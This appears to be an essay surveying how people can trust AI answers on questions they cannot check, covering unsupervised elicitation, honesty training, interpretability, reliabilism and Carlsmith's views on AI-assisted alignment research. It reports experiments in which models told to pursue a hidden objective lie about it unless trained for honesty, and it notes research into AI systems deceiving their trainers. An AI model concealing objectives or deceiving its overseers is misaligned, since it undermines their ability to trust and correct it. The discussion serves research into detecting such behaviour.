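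Another approach uses no human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. Training on these labels worked as well as training on the correct ones for school mathematics and for TruthfulQA, a test about popular misconceptions. For judging which of two chatbot replies is better, it worked much better than training on labels from people hired for the task. The researchers were so sceptical of these results that they reran the method on a new copy of the data without the labels, and one of them reproduced the findings with different code.

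The TruthfulQA result is encouraging, because we would expect a human simulator to repeat the misconceptions. But the correct answers are in any encyclopedia. On a question that nobody has answered, a widely shared mistake can be as consistent as the truth, as it was when astronomers thought the Sun went round the Earth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) calls it unclear whether such methods, or training on easy questions, will work as well on tasks beyond human ability.

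*Spilling the Beans* (2025) also trained models to be honest about small things, using 385 school-level questions. For each question, a model saw one conversation in which it had answered correctly and one in which it had answered wrongly, and it learned to say truthfully which was which when asked. The researchers then instructed models to pursue a hidden objective and questioned them about it. Models with this training usually admitted to the objective, and models without it lied. Honesty about school questions therefore carried over to a very different situation. But the objective was written in the models' instructions, so they only had to repeat it, and the researchers could check the confession.

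*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it for the answer an ideal evaluator would accept. This is a sensible way to use the differences between careless and careful judges, but it is another extrapolation, since the ideal evaluator is better than any used in training. A model might learn what increasingly careful people would believe instead of what is true, and both could lead to the same answers for every evaluator anyone can supply.

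### Putting a representation into words

Newton's theory consists of its statements, so anyone who has read it knows its claims. A predictor can contain information that nobody has put into words, and translating its internal numbers into sentences can introduce errors. In the diamond example, the predictor might record what is at every point in space, while people ask whether the diamond is "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". A translator would find the diamond's position and check which description fits. That is easy only because the predictor and the people both represent the diamond. If the predictor had no counterpart to a human concept, somebody would have to decide what counted as a correct translation.

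Asking a model for its theory doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Alex Flint considers training a network that predicts the motion of planets to also describe the laws behind it. People who don't know Newton's laws can't check the description against them. They can only reward descriptions for being short and plausible, which trains the network to write short, plausible descriptions whether or not they are correct.

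The best reply is that scientists have a version of this problem too. Physicists have disagreed for a century about how to interpret the equations of quantum mechanics, yet they trust the predictions. Scientists also don't ask how a theory arose in the theorist's head. Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* that scientists don't submit measurements of their brain activity with their papers. If a network produces a mathematical theory whose terms refer to things people can measure, scientists can test the theory without examining the network.

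This works for a theory because a theory has many consequences to test. General relativity implied gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015, but in the meantime they could test the same equations on Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight by the Sun. A bare "yes" to the question about the diamond has no other consequences to test. Also, physicists who disagree about quantum mechanics still do the same calculations, whereas a reporter's mistake changes the answer that people act on.

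### Testing something that keeps changing

Astronomers and physicists tested Newton's law for more than two centuries, and the law stayed the same throughout. A trained model can change within months. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime. The March version was right about 98 per cent of the time and the June version about 2 per cent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then noticed that all the test numbers were prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't, so neither was reliably working out the answer. Anyone who had concluded from the March results that GPT-4 could recognise primes would have been wrong about both versions.

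One reply is that a network can be more fixed than any theory. Shen (2022) notes in *Trust in AI* that a network with the same weights, input and random numbers gives the same output anywhere and at any time. Researchers could therefore keep one version and spend decades looking for its failures. In practice, developers replace their models, and users want the better ones.

Theories change too. The Standard Model gave neutrinos no mass until experiments around 2000 forced physicists to revise it. But physicists could say exactly what they had changed, so they could work out which earlier tests still counted. Retraining a network can change all its weights at once, and nobody can tell from the new weights which old test results still hold. Physical laws also have the symmetry in time that Steinhardt found missing in machine learning, so an experiment from 1850 is still evidence today.

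Weaknesses seem to carry over from one network to the next more reliably than successes do. In 2018 Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, brightly coloured picture that makes image classifiers report a toaster, almost regardless of what else is in the photograph. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) describes how the picture fooled several types of classifier, so a developer of a new classifier would have good reason to test it with the same picture. If the new classifier resisted this picture, that would be much weaker evidence that it resists others.

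### Trusting what nobody can explain

People already rely on many things without understanding how they work. Shen's examples include doctors who use electrocardiogram machines, heart patients who check their pulse at first but come to trust their pacemakers, and gamblers who back chess experts on past results alone. He argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting a model, whereas being able to run it at will is both necessary and sufficient.

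Shen makes the argument precise by treating trust as a contract that specifies the inputs a user cares about, the tasks the model must perform on them, and a standard for success. The model's trustworthiness is the probability that it will fulfil the contract, given all the evidence about its behaviour. Anyone who can run the model on any input can collect such evidence without looking inside. Looking inside may not be enough, because programmers who have read every line of a complicated program still test it, and mathematicians have proved that no general method can answer every question about a program's behaviour from its text.

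The argument is sound where somebody can check the model's answers. If a machine part has damage that no instrument can reach, people can run the model but can't score its answers. Shen accepts that they then have to infer the model's behaviour from substitute tasks, and he advises measuring performance directly wherever possible. He also accepts some evidence that doesn't come from running the model. For example, a network whose design makes it ignore the order of its inputs will do so on every input, tested or not. In another of his examples, an analysis found that a network was using spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, so people can predict that it will make mistakes when it sees a spoon without sauce.

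Philosophers have developed a similar defence for computer simulations, which perform too many steps for anyone to follow. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, call it computational reliabilism. On this view, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, while a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck.

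Someone still has to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek list four kinds of evidence: checks on the program and its results, agreement between results under different assumptions, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Each of these also needs support, and Durán and Formanek say they can't answer where the chain of support ends. Durán has since extended the approach from simulations to algorithms more generally. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applies it to medicine and argues that doctors can trust a reliable system without knowing how it works.

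Durán and Formanek claim only that a process that is reliable in one situation will probably be reliable in a similar one, so their theory doesn't settle whether an uncheckable question is similar enough to the checked ones. We also have less evidence for a network's reliability than for a simulation's. Verification, as they define it, checks that a program correctly solves the equations it was written to solve, and validation checks the results against the world. The equations of motion in a weather simulation remain a reason to trust it in a storm stronger than any on record. A trained network usually has no such equations to compare it with, so trust in it depends mostly on validation, which is impossible on uncheckable questions.

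Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, add that reliability belongs to the person and the computer together. If a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced user may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in the other. They also argue that the required success rate depends on how much harm a mistake could do, and that most users will have to rely on independent certification. This seems right, but certifiers also have no way to grade answers that can't be checked.

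Koskinen objects that reliability isn't enough for science. Scientists constantly depend on work they can't check, so they trust colleagues who can take responsibility for it. When they use an instrument they don't understand, they trust the people who built it and understand how it works. If even a network's developers can't follow how it reaches its results, nobody can take responsibility for them in this way. She thinks Durán and Formanek don't solve this problem, because they describe reliance on a process and leave out responsibility.

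Responsibility doesn't make an answer correct, and a network with an excellent record may be a better guide than an honest but mistaken colleague. But Koskinen's account helps explain why trusting an expert differs from trusting a network on a question we can't check. People's trust in experts depends on somebody being able to detect their carelessness or dishonesty. A patient can't check a doctor's diagnosis, but other doctors can, and a doctor who lies or is careless may lose the right to practise.

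### Evidence that links a model to the world

Sullivan (2019), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that link uncertainty, rather than the opacity of networks, limits our understanding. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it describes. Opacity is the wrong concern because a program can calculate a factorial such as 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 in several ways, and a scientist who needs the result has no reason to care which one it uses.

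One of Sullivan's examples is a network that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. Doctors already have good evidence that cancerous moles look different from harmless ones, so the network's success fits what they know. A network meant to recognise people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces has no comparable science behind it, and it may be responding to grooming or pose. Knowing more about the network's weights wouldn't supply the missing science. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, notes that Sullivan compares such networks to scientists' toy models, which show only how something could happen until evidence connects them to the real case.

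Link uncertainty resembles Norton's view that facts about the subject justify an induction, and it is a practical guide to extrapolating. The evidence about moles supports using the network on new patients with ordinary moles, but gives less support for using it on the soles of the feet, where melanomas often look different. To make such judgments, people need to know roughly which features the network relies on. Sullivan accepts this in later work, where she says that what matters is the higher-level features behind the model's decisions rather than the inner detail. Her position therefore requires some interpretability, though less than many people demand, and it offers little help on subjects whose science doesn't exist yet.

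### Designing instead of searching

Flint sees the difficulties Christiano described as an argument against the way people build networks. Training is a search, in which people define a large space of possible programs, write a procedure that scores them, and look for one with a high score. He compares this to a chopstick factory where one department makes sticks of various shapes and another only scores them. Engineers don't make aeroplanes or microwave ovens this way. They design them from principles they understand, and use search for some components at most. Flint argues that if people can't write a scoring procedure that recognises honesty, they need to look inside the system or design it so that they know why it works.

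A designed system is closer to a theory, because its designers can explain why it should work before anyone tests it. The strongest objection to relying on design comes from the history of AI, which one reader summarised as very clever people repeatedly trying to build intelligent systems without search, and not doing well until they used search on a very large scale. Christiano replied that design was a reason for hope but that search was far ahead. He thought AI systems might eventually do the designing themselves, but he preferred to prepare for a world in which search remained dominant.

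Another reader raised a more basic problem. People might understand every part of a learning program when they switch it on, but once it has read a book, it contains things they didn't put there and may not understand. Flint agreed that a well-designed system would probably still search for explanations and plans as it ran. The design would then give people a theory of how the system learns, but not a way to know whether what it has learned is true. Combining designed and learned parts may be more useful. AlphaZero, the chess program, used a hand-written procedure for looking ahead, guided by a network that had learned to judge positions and suggest promising moves. Engineers similarly combine a trusted law with an embedded model.

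### Where people are good judges

How much these differences matter depends on how well people can judge answers they can't check directly. In a 2025 essay on using AI systems to do alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares three kinds of work. In the first, people can measure progress with a single number, such as a language model's loss. Ordinary sciences like biology and physics have no such number, so people have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means. He thinks they have done this well, because they keep correcting their mistakes through experiments and can check mathematics and logic. In conceptual work, such as philosophy, forecasting the distant future and some political debate, people think and argue without ever seeing the answer, and disagreements last much longer.

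Some evidence supports his view of forecasting. In a 2005 book, the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that tens of thousands of predictions by political experts did little better than chance, and worse than simple formulas that projected existing trends. Tetlock could eventually check those forecasts against events, and there is little reason to expect better judgment on questions that nobody ever checks.

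Alignment research includes both empirical and conceptual work. Experiments on how networks behave resemble ordinary science, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that people can judge such experiments when AI systems run them. Arguments about which dangers are likely, or whether an overall safety plan would work, are often conceptual. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. When people can't judge the work, they have to rely on evidence about the process. For an AI system, this means knowing how its behaviour carries over from tasks people can judge to tasks they can't.

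He hopes that AI systems could first do large amounts of experimental work, including testing methods that help people judge harder arguments, and that people would then use those methods on conceptual questions. Researchers have already made some conceptual questions testable. For example, whether an AI system might deceive its trainers was once almost entirely a matter of argument, but researchers can now run experiments on parts of it.

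We don't know how far the methods will extend. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained people could judge a new result in string theory, even if they divided the work into small pieces and listened to AI systems debate it. He suggests that string theorists might have the same trouble judging results from an AI system much better than they are. For now he asks only for systems that match the best human researchers, and the work of such systems should be easier to judge. But he notes that alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good, so it isn't clear whose judgment the system would have to match.
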